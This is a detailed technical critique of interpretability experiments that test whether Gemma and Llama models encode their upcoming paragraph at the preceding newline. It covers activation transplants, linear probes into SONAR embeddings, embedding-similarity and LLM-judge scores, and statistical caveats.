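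Embedding models also tend to give extra weight to the beginning of a text. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant filler into documents and compared the new embeddings with the originals. Filler at the start lowered the similarity by up to 12.3% more than filler at the end. The bias remained when they shuffled the sentences, so it doesn't come only from writers putting their main point first. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found a similar pattern in most of the models it covered. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the embedding of the full text had a similarity of 0.87 to the embedding of its opening segment, 0.75 to the middle and 0.73 to the end.

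Lee and colleagues did not test the encoder that scored the Gemma paragraphs, and the size of the bias varied a lot between the models they tested. If this encoder has the same bias, a paragraph that opens with the right topic name will score well even if the rest strays from that topic.

The mean distances to the original paragraph were:

| How Gemma generated the text | Mean cosine distance | Standard deviation |
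|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.973 | 0.06 |
| Blank prompt plus one revealed token | 0.616 | 0.293 |
| Blank prompt plus two revealed tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Transplant | 0.214 | 0.210 |

Texts from the blank prompt were essentially unrelated to the originals, as expected. When Pochinkov and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the transplanted texts fell in the same clusters as the originals from the same instruction, while texts from the blank prompt were scattered. The transplant therefore does more than make Gemma write a generic explanatory paragraph, because generic paragraphs would not consistently fall in the matching cluster.

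The standard deviation for the transplant is almost as large as the mean. Since a cosine distance can't be below zero, the distribution is probably lopsided, with many texts very close to the original and a minority far from it. A lower average could then mean that fewer texts are completely off topic, with little change in the texts that were already on topic.

### Why the baseline reveals tokens

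The gap between 0.973 and 0.214 overstates what the transplant achieves, because an all-layer transplant also supplies the next token. If that token is "Renewable", the receiving run may continue with "energy" because the two words often occur together. A state that held only the next token could therefore easily score better than the blank prompt.

Leaving the final layer out of the transplant would probably do little to remove the hint, because the layers just below it already contain most of what the model needs to predict the token, and the final layer would compute the prediction again. Leaving out more layers would eventually remove the hint, but could also remove information about the topic.

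Pochinkov and colleagues instead left the transplant intact and gave the comparison run the same help by revealing true tokens. With one token revealed, the mean distance was 0.616, roughly what one would expect from a state that encoded only the next token. The transplant's mean distance was far lower, at 0.214, so the first token alone can't explain the result.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the transplant, because the revealed token is always the one that began the original paragraph, whereas the transplant run samples its own first token. At a temperature of 0.3, that token will usually be a likely one, but it may differ from the original.

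Revealing a second token goes beyond what the objection requires, since the final layer fixes only one. With two tokens revealed, the mean distance is much lower, at 0.303, but still 0.089 higher than with the transplant. Relative to the blank prompt, the transplant lowers the distance by 0.759 and two revealed tokens lower it by 0.670, or 88% as much.

### How certain the remaining advantage is

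A t-test comparing the transplant with two revealed tokens gave $t = -8.79$ and a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-18}$. The published means and standard deviations lead to nearly the same figure if all 1,000 texts in each group count as independent observations:

$$t \approx \frac{0.214 - 0.303}{\sqrt{(0.210^2 + 0.239^2)/1000}} \approx -8.8$$

The texts cover only 20 pairs of topics, and the 50 low-temperature texts on each pair are likely to be very similar. The transplant probably works better for some topics than others, so extra texts on the same pair probably add little evidence beyond the first few.

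Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for data like this because they account for the similarity of scores within a group. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, clustered errors were about three times as large as ordinary ones. A correction of that size would reduce the t-statistic here to about −2.9. In the extreme case where all 50 texts on a pair scored the same, there would be only 20 independent observations and the t-statistic would be about −1.2, which could easily arise by chance.

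The ordinary test might also understate the evidence, because both groups of texts cover the same topics. Miller advises comparing scores item by item in such cases, which removes the variation from some items being harder than others. The published averages are not enough to make either correction. The advantage over two tokens is probably real, but much less certain than the p-value implies. The advantage over one token is more certain, because even the extreme correction would leave a t-statistic of about −5.

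### Two tokens or a topic

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that most, but not all, of the information seems to be in the first two tokens. The distances don't show that the newline state encodes the next two tokens and little else, because those tokens often name the paragraph's topic. A state that encoded renewable energy as a subject would lead to much the same text as one that encoded the upcoming words "Renewable energy", so the two would get about the same score.

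In a later online post, Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs typically name the topic in the first token. They also describe an instruction that forbids Gemma to mention either topic explicitly, and say the original study used it too. However, the instruction quoted in the 2024 paper contains no such ban, and the original paragraphs printed there begin with the topic's name. The scores also suggest that Gemma named the topics, since two tokens probably couldn't reduce the distance to 0.303 otherwise. The ban would have improved the test, because the opening tokens would have revealed much less about the subject.

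### Longer topic names

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried more complex topics, to see whether the newline state holds anything beyond the next one or two tokens. They tested dozens of examples informally, without running the full experiment, and concluded that the state captures only part of the topic. The appendix shows three of the topics, with the start of three transplanted outputs for each.

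For "Alternative energy storage", the original paragraph opened with the full phrase. All three transplanted outputs began with "Alternative energy sources are becoming increasingly" and went on to topics such as solar panels and wind turbines. They kept the general subject but lost the focus on storage. This is roughly what we would expect if the state encoded the first two words and the model continued with the most common phrase. It would also fit a state that encoded alternative energy as a broad subject without the narrower one, so we can't tell from this example which explanation is right.

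It does suggest a limit to the transplant's advantage. A third revealed token would probably have supplied "storage", and the blank prompt would then have done better than the transplant on this topic. The main experiment stopped at two revealed tokens, so it is unclear whether the transplant would still have done better overall with three.

The result for "Astrophysics recent findings" was worse, because the transplanted outputs kept the idea of recent progress but not the field of science. The original paragraph began "Astrophysics has recently made strides", while two of the transplanted outputs were about recent advances in artificial intelligence and the third was about its use in healthcare.

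All three outputs began with "Recent". Because the transplant copies the final layer, "Recent" was presumably a likely first word in the source run too, even though the original paragraph started with "Astrophysics". If the source run had started with "Recent", it could have attended a few words later to the instruction and found the name of the field. The receiving run had only the newline state, and any information about astrophysics in that state was too weak to determine the subject. Gemma then wrote about AI, perhaps because sentences about recent advances often continue that way. So a model may not need to store the topic at the newline when it can look it up later.

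The most informative example is "Renewable energy sources", where all three outputs opened with an unrelated disclaimer. In two of them, Gemma wrote that the information was for general knowledge and did not replace professional advice, then began a sentence with "Renewable energy sources are becoming increasingly popular". These two disclaimers were 25 and 22 words long. In the third, the disclaimer turned into a remark about AI in healthcare, and the part shown does not mention energy.

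In the two successful outputs, the opening tokens don't indicate the subject. A blank prompt followed by "It is" would be very unlikely to lead to text about renewable energy. Unless it was a coincidence, the topic must have come from the transplanted state. It was still available more than 20 words later because the newline stays in the context, where every later token can attend to it. A state that encoded only the next two tokens could not have produced these texts.

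Coincidence is hard to rule out completely, because renewable energy is a common subject for general explanatory writing, and Pochinkov and colleagues don't report how often Gemma writes about it after a disclaimer when there is no transplant. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since the exact phrase appears in two of the three outputs. But the researchers describe the case as very unusual, and they picked it from dozens of informal trials. It is good evidence that a newline state can carry a topic past unrelated text, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

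The embedding score might also be too low for such outputs. If the encoder gives extra weight to the opening, a disclaimer at the start would make the paragraph's embedding less similar to the original's, even if the topic carried over. In the main experiment, this could have lowered the transplant's score in any run that began with unrelated words.

A more systematic version of the disclaimer case would begin every run with the same uninformative sentence, using transplants from different topic pairs in some runs and no transplant in others. Because the visible text would be identical, any match to the original topic after that sentence would have to come from the state. This would answer the first-token objection more fully than revealed tokens do.

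### One model and no ceiling

All the results come from one model writing short explanatory paragraphs on request. Pochinkov and colleagues expect them to generalise to other transformers, which is reasonable but untested in the paper. Generating all the texts took 24 hours on two mid-range graphics cards, so repeating the experiment on a second model of similar size would have taken fairly little compute. More topic pairs would have helped even more, because having only 20 strongly affects the statistics.

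The paper also lacks a regeneration baseline, in which the model writes the paragraph again with the whole original context available. The new paragraph would still differ from the first because sampling is random, and without knowing by how much, it is hard to judge whether a distance of 0.214 is close to the best possible result. If the typical baseline distance were 0.20, the transplant would have recovered nearly everything the score can detect, whereas at 0.05 a good deal would be missing.

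The team already had most of the data for this comparison. The 50 texts for each topic pair are separate attempts at the same instruction, so the distances between their second paragraphs would have given a good estimate of ordinary variation. In their later work on Llama, Pochinkov and colleagues included regenerated paragraphs, whose average similarity to the originals was 0.82, or a distance of 0.18. That figure comes from a different model writing on much more varied subjects, so it can't serve as the missing ceiling for Gemma.

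## Recovering upcoming paragraphs from varied text in Llama 3.2

In the Gemma experiment, every text switched between two unrelated topics on request, and the new paragraph usually opened with the name of its topic. Ordinary text rarely has these features. Pochinkov and colleagues' 2025 follow-up, *ParaScopes*, repeated the transplant on a large and varied set of texts from a smaller model, and also trained a linear map to read the same states. The transplants produced paragraphs somewhat less similar to the originals than paragraphs begun with the first five tokens of the originals. The linear map did slightly better than the five tokens on overall similarity, but its paragraphs contained very little correct detail.

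### Texts and comparison runs

The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has three billion parameters and 28 layers. To get varied material, the team took excerpts from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and had Gemma 2 27B turn each one into a writing request. Each request specified a document type, a title, topics to cover and a rough length. Llama then wrote the documents at a temperature of 0.3, and the team split them at every double newline.

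The experiment used Llama's own writing because the model's hidden states could hardly contain information about a paragraph it was never likely to write. Since the text was split at double newlines, a "paragraph" can be a heading or a single quotation as well as ordinary prose.

The transplant works as it did in Gemma, and the paper calls it Continuation ParaScope. After each transplant, Llama generated up to 128 tokens.

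For comparison, Llama also generated text from the blank prompt alone and from the blank prompt plus one, five or ten true tokens of the paragraph. The team left out paragraphs where the revealed tokens would have made up more than half the text, so the ten-token figures cover only paragraphs of at least 20 tokens. They included the regeneration baseline that the Gemma experiment lacked.

### A linear map to a text embedding

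The other method, TAE ParaScope, uses a text auto-encoder, in which an encoder network compresses a text into one vector and a decoder network reconstructs the text from that vector alone. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) trained the one used here, *SONAR*, mainly to translate between 200 languages. Part of the training pulled the vectors of translations towards each other, so a vector's position depends more on the text's meaning than on its exact words.

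Each paragraph has a SONAR vector $e$ of 1,024 numbers. The team trained a linear map to predict this vector from the state of the double newline before the paragraph:

$$\hat{e} = W\tilde{r} + b$$

Here $\tilde{r}$ contains what the attention and MLP parts of each layer added to the residual stream at the newline, with every number rescaled to a similar range. SONAR's decoder then turns $\hat{e}$ into text. If the prediction is good, the text should resemble the paragraph Llama was about to write.

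The team had described the experiment earlier in an online post, which differs from the paper on which layers feed the map. In the paper, the input is 24 vectors from the final 12 layers. In the post, the main text gives the first half of the network, while the appendix gives the second half and an input of 61,440 numbers, which is 20 vectors of Llama's size, or ten layers. "First half" is probably a slip, because the appendix also reports that the later layers alone worked about as well as the whole network. The dataset is also different, with 100,000 documents in the post and a million in the paper. These differences are unlikely to change the results much, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which layers and dataset size were used.

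By either account, the map has more than 60 million weights, and according to the paper, the team trained it on 100,000 samples. So it can learn a lot about how Llama's documents usually continue.

### Similarity to the original paragraph

The main score was the cosine similarity between embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is one minus the distance used for Gemma. The raw numbers are hard to interpret, because even unrelated texts score about 0.20 and a regenerated paragraph only 0.82. It helps to express each average $s$ as a share of the distance between those two baselines:

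$$\text{share} = \frac{s - s_{\text{blank}}}{s_{\text{regenerated}} - s_{\text{blank}}}$$

The table also includes scores from a second embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and from BLEURT, a learned measure of text similarity from machine translation research.

| How the text was produced | Qwen3 similarity | Share | all-mpnet similarity | BLEURT | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 0% | not given | 0.192 | 0% |
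| Transplant | 0.43 | 37% | 0.33 | 0.364 | 40% |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 48% | 0.44 | 0.396 | 48% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 56% | 0.51 | 0.404 | 50% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 100% | 0.82 | 0.619 | 100% |

The order is the same on all three measures, but the gaps vary. The linear map scores clearly higher than five revealed tokens with both embedding models, but barely higher on BLEURT. The transplant scores lower than five tokens by 0.07 with one embedding model and by 0.11 with the other.

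The paper doesn't give the blank-prompt figure for Llama needed to calculate shares with all-mpnet. With the same encoder, Gemma's blank-prompt texts had a similarity of about 0.03. If Llama's figure were close to that, the shares would be roughly 38% for the transplant, 52% for five tokens and 61% for the linear map, so the choice of encoder probably makes little difference to the overall results.

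That encoder also allows a rough comparison between the two experiments. The transplant's average similarity was 0.79 in Gemma and only 0.33 in Llama. The revealed-token runs, which contain no transplanted state, also got worse. Two true tokens were enough for a similarity of 0.70 in Gemma, while five gave 0.44 in Llama. Llama may be worse at continuing a text from a few words, but the main reason is probably that the opening words of these paragraphs reveal much less about the subject. The lower transplant score therefore doesn't establish that the smaller model's newline carries much less.

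### What "equivalent to five tokens" means

Pochinkov and colleagues say that the decoded information is equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. On average, a paragraph decoded from the newline state is about as similar to the original as one that Llama writes after seeing the first five true tokens. This doesn't mean that they recovered the next five tokens.

Generated text can match the original's opening words but not its subject, or the subject but few of the opening words. In one of the paper's examples, the original paragraph began "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy". The transplanted output matched at least the first five tokens, beginning "In conclusion, the concept of", but went on to discuss nothingness in physics and philosophy. For a paragraph about a poetry conference, the linear map's text had the right subject, but only the first word of its opening matched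 the original.

The first five tokens also reveal much more about some paragraphs than others. "Understanding your migraine triggers" identifies the subject. In an example from the team's online post, a heading for an organic pumpkin soup recipe, the first token is a formatting mark and the first five end at "Simple Recipe for an", before any mention of soup. The five-token baseline averages over openings like these, so it doesn't represent a fixed amount of information.

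The scale is also short, since the team found no substantial improvement after about 20 tokens in a separate check that revealed up to 100 true tokens. Five tokens already cover 48% of the distance to a regenerated paragraph, so matching them is more of an achievement than it may sound. The transplant comes close but falls below the five-token baseline on every measure that the team reports for both, and only the linear map supports the "or more".

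This comparison may slightly disadvantage the transplant. Lee and colleagues found that embedding models give extra weight to the start of a text, and the paper mentions this as a possible confounder. If the team scored the revealed tokens as part of the text, the baseline that received them matched the original word for word at the start. Similarity may also drop for very short paragraphs, such as headings, because Llama would have stopped after the heading in the original document but may keep writing from a blank prompt.

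### Subject and detail as judged by a language model

A similarity score can't distinguish a paragraph that is vaguely right throughout from one that gets some facts right and others wrong. It is also not very sensitive to missing material. When Lee and colleagues deleted half of a document's sentences from the middle, the median similarity to the full document was still 95%. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o-mini compare each text with the original using a rubric. They required it to give brief reasons before each score, and adjusted the procedure until the scores mostly agreed with their own impressions.

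The subject match scale goes up to 4. A 2 means related fields, such as history and archaeology, a 3 means the same general subject, and a 4 means the same specific focus. The detail scale goes up to 3. A 1 means the texts share basic details without specifics, a 2 means they share details with some supporting facts, and a 3 means the matches are precise or technical. On both scales, 0 means no match and −1 means the texts have nothing to compare.

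| How the text was produced | Subject: 2 or higher | Detail: 1 or higher | Detail: 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 4% | not given | not given |
| Transplant | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Five revealed tokens | 55% | 55% | 17% |
| Ten revealed tokens | 51% | not given | not given |
| Linear map | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Regeneration | 99% | not given | 79% |

The linear map is far better than the transplant at recovering the subject and far worse at recovering supporting facts, where the transplant does about as well as revealing five tokens. When Llama regenerated the paragraph with the whole context in view, it still failed to reproduce moderate detail in about a fifth of cases, since it had many reasonable ways to write the same paragraph, so 100% isn't the right standard for detail.

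The 55% for subject after five revealed tokens, which comes from the online post, is higher than the 51% after ten, although more true text should help. The ten-token runs leave out more short paragraphs, but that seems unlikely to explain the reversal. At the next threshold down, a vaguely similar field, the post reports 84% for ten tokens and 62% for five, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The linear map scored 83% at that lower threshold, level with ten tokens, so it is safer to say that the map matches ten tokens on subject than that it beats them.

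The lowest detail threshold is also very lenient. More transplants shared "basic details" with the original (52%) than had a related subject (43%), so the judge must have given some credit to paragraphs on unrelated subjects. Without a figure for the blank prompt, it is hard to know how many of the 52% are meaningful. The figures for supporting facts are more informative.

The judged scores also help to interpret the transplant's average similarity. According to the post, about 53% of transplants were in at least a vaguely similar field and 43% in a related one. Nearly half therefore missed completely, and only a tenth fell in between. Suppose that the 43% came as close to the original as a regenerated paragraph and that the rest were no better than blank-prompt text. The average similarity would be

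$$0.43 \times 0.82 + 0.57 \times 0.20 \approx 0.47$$

which is not far from the actual 0.43. The 37% share therefore seems to reflect how often the transplant works more than how well it works when it does. This fits the team's own impression from reading the outputs, which was that the transplant is often either quite accurate or completely off.

The same calculation for the linear map, with 76% of its texts on a related subject, gives 0.67, well above its actual 0.55. Its texts are usually on the right subject, but they must be considerably further from the original than a regenerated paragraph would be.

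### Why the two methods go wrong in different ways

The paper prints five randomly chosen paragraphs with both decoded versions. None of the five transplants names the original's subject, so readers never see one of the accurate cases. The failures are still informative, especially two of them.

The first original paragraph closed an article on migraine and began "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step". The transplanted output also began with "Understanding" but was about sleep. It explained the value of a regular sleep schedule and ended by urging the reader to take the first step towards better sleep. The linear map's version was about migraine, but it did little more than repeat in every sentence that understanding and preventing symptoms helps to manage and prevent them.

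The other original paragraph described the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto, including its dates, attendance and the names of several guests. The transplant produced a fluent report on a conference, with placeholders instead of facts: "The [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]", on the latest advances in "[Field]". The linear map produced text about the "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019", held in Cologne on its 35th anniversary.

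In both cases the transplant kept the type of paragraph but lost the subject. As in Gemma's astrophysics example, the model could get the subject from the earlier text while writing the original, so the newline may have needed to carry little more than the next word and the type of paragraph. The blank prompt contained no other information, so Llama wrote about a common health topic in one case and used placeholders in the other.

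Yet the linear map recovered migraine and poetry from the same newline states, so those states contained some information about the subject that the transplant did not bring out. A trained map can give a large weight to a faint signal that has little effect on Llama's own layers in this setting. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest in the online post that the transplant might work better if they scaled up the transferred activations or generated several continuations and kept the best, but they did neither in the main experiment.

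The linear map's texts are probably vague because of how the team trained it. The online post attributes the incoherence to the training objective, mean squared error, which penalises the squared distance between the predicted and true vectors. When a state is compatible with many paragraphs, the prediction that minimises this error is the average of their vectors. Reports on poetry conferences are all about poetry but name different cities, so the average would keep the subject and blur the rest. The map's error on held-out paragraphs was 0.784. If the team rescaled the target vectors to a variance of one, as seems likely, the map explained only about 22% of the variation between paragraphs.

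SONAR itself is less likely to have lost the details, since a vector from its encoder can evidently hold a name like Toronto. Duquenne and colleagues show a long sentence about a professor of medicine that kept his name, his university and its city after being encoded and decoded. Llama's paragraphs were also reconstructed well, with a similarity of 0.94.

The decoder explains where Cologne came from. It has to write fluent text even from a blurred vector, and Duquenne and colleagues warn that its own language modelling may supply information that the vector lacks. The wrong city and anniversary are therefore not evidence of what Llama had encoded about the upcoming paragraph. The same warning applies to correct details, though at 3% there are few of them.

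An average of many vectors may also be unlike any vector the decoder was trained on, which would explain the clumsy writing. According to the post, GPT-4o-mini rated only 2% of the linear map's texts as mostly coherent, compared with 53% of the transplants and 81% of the regenerated paragraphs. Some of the map's low score for detail may result from this incoherence.

The team also trained a more complex map, a network with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, but it scored about the same as the linear map with both all-mpnet and BLEURT. The two trained maps did well on largely the same paragraphs, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their scores. The correlation between the linear map and the transplant was only 0.43. The maps and the transplant therefore seem to use partly different information, or at least to fail for different reasons.

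### Upcoming subject or current subject

The linear map may score high on subject simply because most articles stay on one subject. A map trained on thousands of documents would learn this. It could then use a record of the current subject to produce text on the right subject, with few correct details, even if Llama had computed nothing specific to the next paragraph. The results are close to this pattern.

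The Gemma experiment avoided this problem by forcing a change of topic at the newline. The varied text is more realistic but doesn't force that change. The transplant has the same weakness, since Llama could pick up the old subject from the state and continue with it.

Two more comparisons would help a lot. The first is the similarity between each original paragraph and the one before it, which would show how much of the linear map's 0.55 comes from continuity alone. The second is a map trained the same way on the same target, but from an embedding of the preceding text instead of Llama's states. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of control in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, on stories from four larger models. Hidden states beat the text-only predictors for the type of the next event, but not for any later event.

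Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that a sufficiently complex probe could infer plans that aren't there from correlations in the data. But their definition of planning makes this hard to rule out, because a model counts as planning at the scale of paragraphs if information about an upcoming paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, cite this line of work and reject the definition. Their counterexample is a model that only counts upwards in twos, which nobody would say was planning even though a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead.

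They would call it planning only if a representation of the later content causes the model to produce that content and also shapes the words leading up to it. The linear map provides no evidence on either point. The transplant provides a little evidence on the first, because the transplanted state changes what Llama writes next. Whether or not this counts as planning, the results are still interesting as a measure of how much the hidden state at one newline reveals about the upcoming text.

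### Outlines of whole documents

The team also trained a linear map to predict an outline of the entire document from the state of the newline after the writing request, before Llama had written anything. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters read the finished documents and wrote the target outlines, each with four or five numbered points, and SONAR turned each outline into a vector. The team did not run a transplant version of this test.

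GPT-4o-mini scored the decoded outlines against the originals. About 61% had at least a minor match in subject and 54% at least a moderate one, but only 24% shared even minimal detail. For single paragraphs, the linear map had reached 57% on minimal detail. (The paper's section on outlines gives that figure as 52%, which is the transplant's score in the main results.)

The decoded outlines printed as examples are poor. An outline on college costs and student loans came out as a list of school expenditure by grade, with the line "Increased Expenditure" repeated until the end. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species just over a metre tall, became one about small dinosaurs. The best example was on waterfowl along the Pacific coast of North America. Its decoded version mentioned Pacific waterfowl and their habitats, but not which species had increased or declined.

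Even the subject matches are weak evidence that Llama had prepared the document. The request had just given the title and the topics to cover, so a map could get the subject right from a state that only summarised the request. A fair test would compare the outline decoded from the newline with one predicted from the text of the request alone, which might well be better.

The failure on detail is ambiguous too. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that this small model either doesn't plan whole documents or doesn't store the plan in a form that a linear map can read. SONAR may also have contributed, because its developers designed it for sentences and an outline is a nested list of short phrases. The team measured how much SONAR lost when it encoded and decoded the true paragraphs, but they report no such figure for outlines. Some of the repetition and confusion could therefore have come from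 the decoder, even if the map's predictions were good.

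## Which token and which layers carry the next paragraph

In the paragraph experiments described so far, Pochinkov and colleagues transplanted the double newline's state at every layer. For *ParaScopes*, they also transplanted states from nearby tokens, put double newlines in the wrong places, and mixed layers from two different runs. Text on the next paragraph's topic appeared abruptly when the transplanted state came from the double newline, and layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the most influence. They conclude that the model plans a paragraph only when it is about to write it. However, transplanting a state and letting the model write freely is a poor way to detect content that the model is holding for later.

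### Ten tokens on either side of the boundary

The team used Gemma 2 9B for the position scan because Llama 3 merges a full stop and the double newline after it into one token. Gemma keeps them separate, so the team could test the end of a paragraph and the break individually. They again used texts with a forced change of topic, covering 20 topic pairs.

For each text, they saved the hidden states at every layer for each token within ten places of the double newline. They then transplanted each token's states into the blank prompt, generated 64 continuations and used text embeddings to compare these with the original paragraphs. In the example they describe in detail, the first paragraph is about blockchain and the second is about ancient Mayan architecture.

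| Source of the state | Second paragraph, average of 20 pairs | Example: blockchain | Example: Mayan architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boundary | 0.12 (± 0.08) | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 |
| Double newline | 0.48 (± 0.15) | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 |
| After the boundary | 0.65 (± 0.12) | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 |

The similarity of 0.12 before the boundary is probably no higher than two unrelated explanatory paragraphs would score. In the example, states from after the boundary lead to text with a similarity of 0.10–0.20 to the blockchain paragraph, although Gemma is no longer writing about blockchain. The similarity to Mayan architecture before the boundary is no higher.

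The rise from 0.12 to 0.48 at the double newline is too large to be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the 20 pairs, the rise is about nine times its standard error.

The further rise to 0.65 is easier to explain, because tokens after the boundary belong to the second paragraph and their states already contain information about some of its opening words. A transplant from there resembles a revealed-token baseline, so the higher score doesn't show that Gemma is predicting further ahead.

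The 0.48 is much lower than the 0.79 from the first Gemma study, where Pochinkov and colleagues transplanted the state of the same token in the same model. A likely reason is that the later tests banned naming either topic, which makes the first word a weaker hint. If so, 0.48 is the better estimate of what the newline carries beyond the topic's name.

### What a mid-sentence state can reveal

Pochinkov and colleagues call the scan moderate evidence that Gemma 2 9B is "relatively myopic" and mostly focuses on the current paragraph. They think the model typically creates or refines its plan when it processes the double newline. They also use these tests to explain why they could recover so little of Llama's document outlines, suggesting that the small model doesn't plan at the scale of a whole document. But a scan of paragraph breaks in Gemma is very weak evidence about document outlines in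 Llama.

Even for Gemma, the method can miss a topic that the transplanted state contains. Suppose the state comes from the word "ledger" in a sentence about a shared ledger that records transactions. The transplant copies the final layer, so the receiving run will probably start with "that" and finish the sentence. To reach Mayan architecture, it would have to complete the blockchain paragraph, start another and take the new topic from the transplanted state. Even then, most of the text would be about blockchain, and embedding models tend to give extra weight to the beginning. The state could therefore contain the second topic clearly and still score about 0.12.

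The scores for the current topic also suggest that the test isn't very sensitive. States from inside the blockchain paragraph lead to text with a similarity of only 0.45–0.55 to that paragraph. Part of the reason is that a continuation from near the end of a paragraph need not resemble the whole paragraph.

The objection is much weaker for the last token before the boundary. If that token is a full stop, the source run's next token was the double newline, so the receiving run will usually produce a double newline next too and start a new paragraph. That newline can attend to the transplanted full stop and almost nothing else. If the full stop's state contained the second topic, the topic would have a good chance of appearing in the generated text.

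In the blockchain example, the range of 0.05–0.15 appears to cover all ten positions before the boundary, so even the last one did not lead to text about Mayan architecture. This is the scan's best evidence for the just-in-time reading, but it comes from one position in one text. The published average for the 20 pairs combines that last position with the nine before it.

### Double newlines in the wrong place

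The team also tested whether the double newline itself causes the model to prepare the next paragraph. They replaced tokens up to ten places before or after the boundary with a double newline, ran Gemma on the altered text and transplanted the hidden state at the new double newline. The average similarity to the original second paragraph was 0.62 (± 0.14) at the true boundary, 0.45 (± 0.12) five tokens before it and 0.31 (± 0.13) five tokens after it. The effect varied a lot depending on which token was replaced (standard deviation 0.18).

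At the true boundary, a double newline replaces a double newline, so nothing changes. The result should match the 0.48 from the position scan, but it is 0.14 higher. With 20 texts in each test, this gap is about three standard errors, and the paper doesn't explain it. Small differences between the two tests are therefore not informative.

The difference between ordinary tokens and inserted newlines is much larger. Ordinary tokens before the boundary scored 0.12 on average, while a newline inserted five tokens early scored 0.45. Changing one token was enough to bring in much of the second topic, even though the first paragraph was unfinished.

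This supports the just-in-time reading and makes it more specific, because the newline seems to trigger the change of topic wherever it appears. The topic most likely comes from the user's instruction, which the newline can attend to directly. If so, what the team calls planning is mostly looking up what the user asked for next. Texts where the prompt doesn't give Gemma the second topic would be a better test, since there would be no topic to look up.

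The similarity declines gradually as the newline moves earlier, for at least two possible reasons. Gemma may prepare for the second paragraph towards the end of the first, so an earlier newline has less of that preparation to draw on. Or it may sometimes treat the misplaced newline as an error and resume the interrupted sentence. The second explanation would also explain the high variance, because a newline after a complete clause looks much more like a real paragraph break than one after "the".

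The inserted newlines don't show whether ordinary tokens hold content for later. Gemma computes a new state for the newline, with the instruction available, so the result doesn't show what the original token's state contained. It does show that a low score for an ordinary token doesn't mean the model was unable to start the second paragraph, since the context already contained enough to do so five tokens before the boundary.

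A newline five tokens after the boundary scored 0.31, compared with 0.65 for ordinary tokens in that region. This newline comes after only a few words of the second paragraph, and the user asked for nothing beyond that paragraph, so Gemma has no definite topic to write about next. If the newline's state only summarized the surrounding text, transplanting it would still have led to the second topic. The low score therefore suggests that the transplant picks up upcoming content and not just the current subject.

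A modified transplant would test the ordinary tokens more directly. The researcher could place the state from five tokens before the boundary in the blank prompt and add an unaltered double newline after it. The newline could attend to that state but not to the instruction. If the model then wrote about Mayan architecture, that state must have contained information about the topic. The published tests don't include this version.

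### Content held for later tokens

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a hidden state might help to predict later text. In pre-caching, the model computes features for later use, even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that most help the current prediction also happen to be useful later. If only breadcrumbs exist, we would not expect the hidden state of a token in a sentence about blockchain to carry information about Mayan architecture. If the model pre-caches, the hidden state might carry that information, but the continuation test would probably miss it.

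*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares the two explanations in Gemma 2. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features the maps used. Features with a high score for pre-caching contributed less than features directly useful for the current prediction. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs over implicit planning.

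The finding suggests that much of the look-ahead in Gemma 2 is incidental, which fits the team's description of the model as myopic. It also suggests that Gemma 2 has some features meant for later tokens, and that a reader trained to predict upcoming text makes relatively little use of them. Failure to recover future text in the paragraph scan is therefore weak evidence that a state holds nothing for later tokens.

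A much larger model can hold content unrelated to its next words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. They read its hidden states with a lens that estimates which words a state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts. Partway through "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange". In the last few layers, it was "edly", the rest of the word being copied.

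If someone transplanted that state into a blank prompt, the continuation would presumably start with "edly", and oranges might never come up. Such content can surface later, though. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers added a direction for "lightning" to the states of the user's message, and the model didn't produce the word until it reported an implanted thought.

These results show that the blind spot is real, but they don't show that Gemma was representing Mayan architecture while writing about blockchain. Sonnet 4.5 was explicitly told to think about fruit, and without such instructions the target concepts almost never appeared in the readings. A model asked to write about a second topic later doesn't have to represent that topic in the meantime, especially when it can retrieve it from the prompt.

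Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example closer to ordinary writing. They trained a model to describe hidden states in words and applied it to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions consistently mentioned the new language well before the first token in it. But they also suggested that Claude represented the user as a non-native speaker of English, so the language could have been part of its representation of the user rather than something stored for the reply.

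Content might also be spread over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention this as one possible reason their attempts to change a planned rhyme at a single newline worked only about half the time. Pochinkov and colleagues say the same could be true of paragraphs. If ten tokens each held a small part of the next topic, every transplant of a single token could fail even though the model had the whole topic available.

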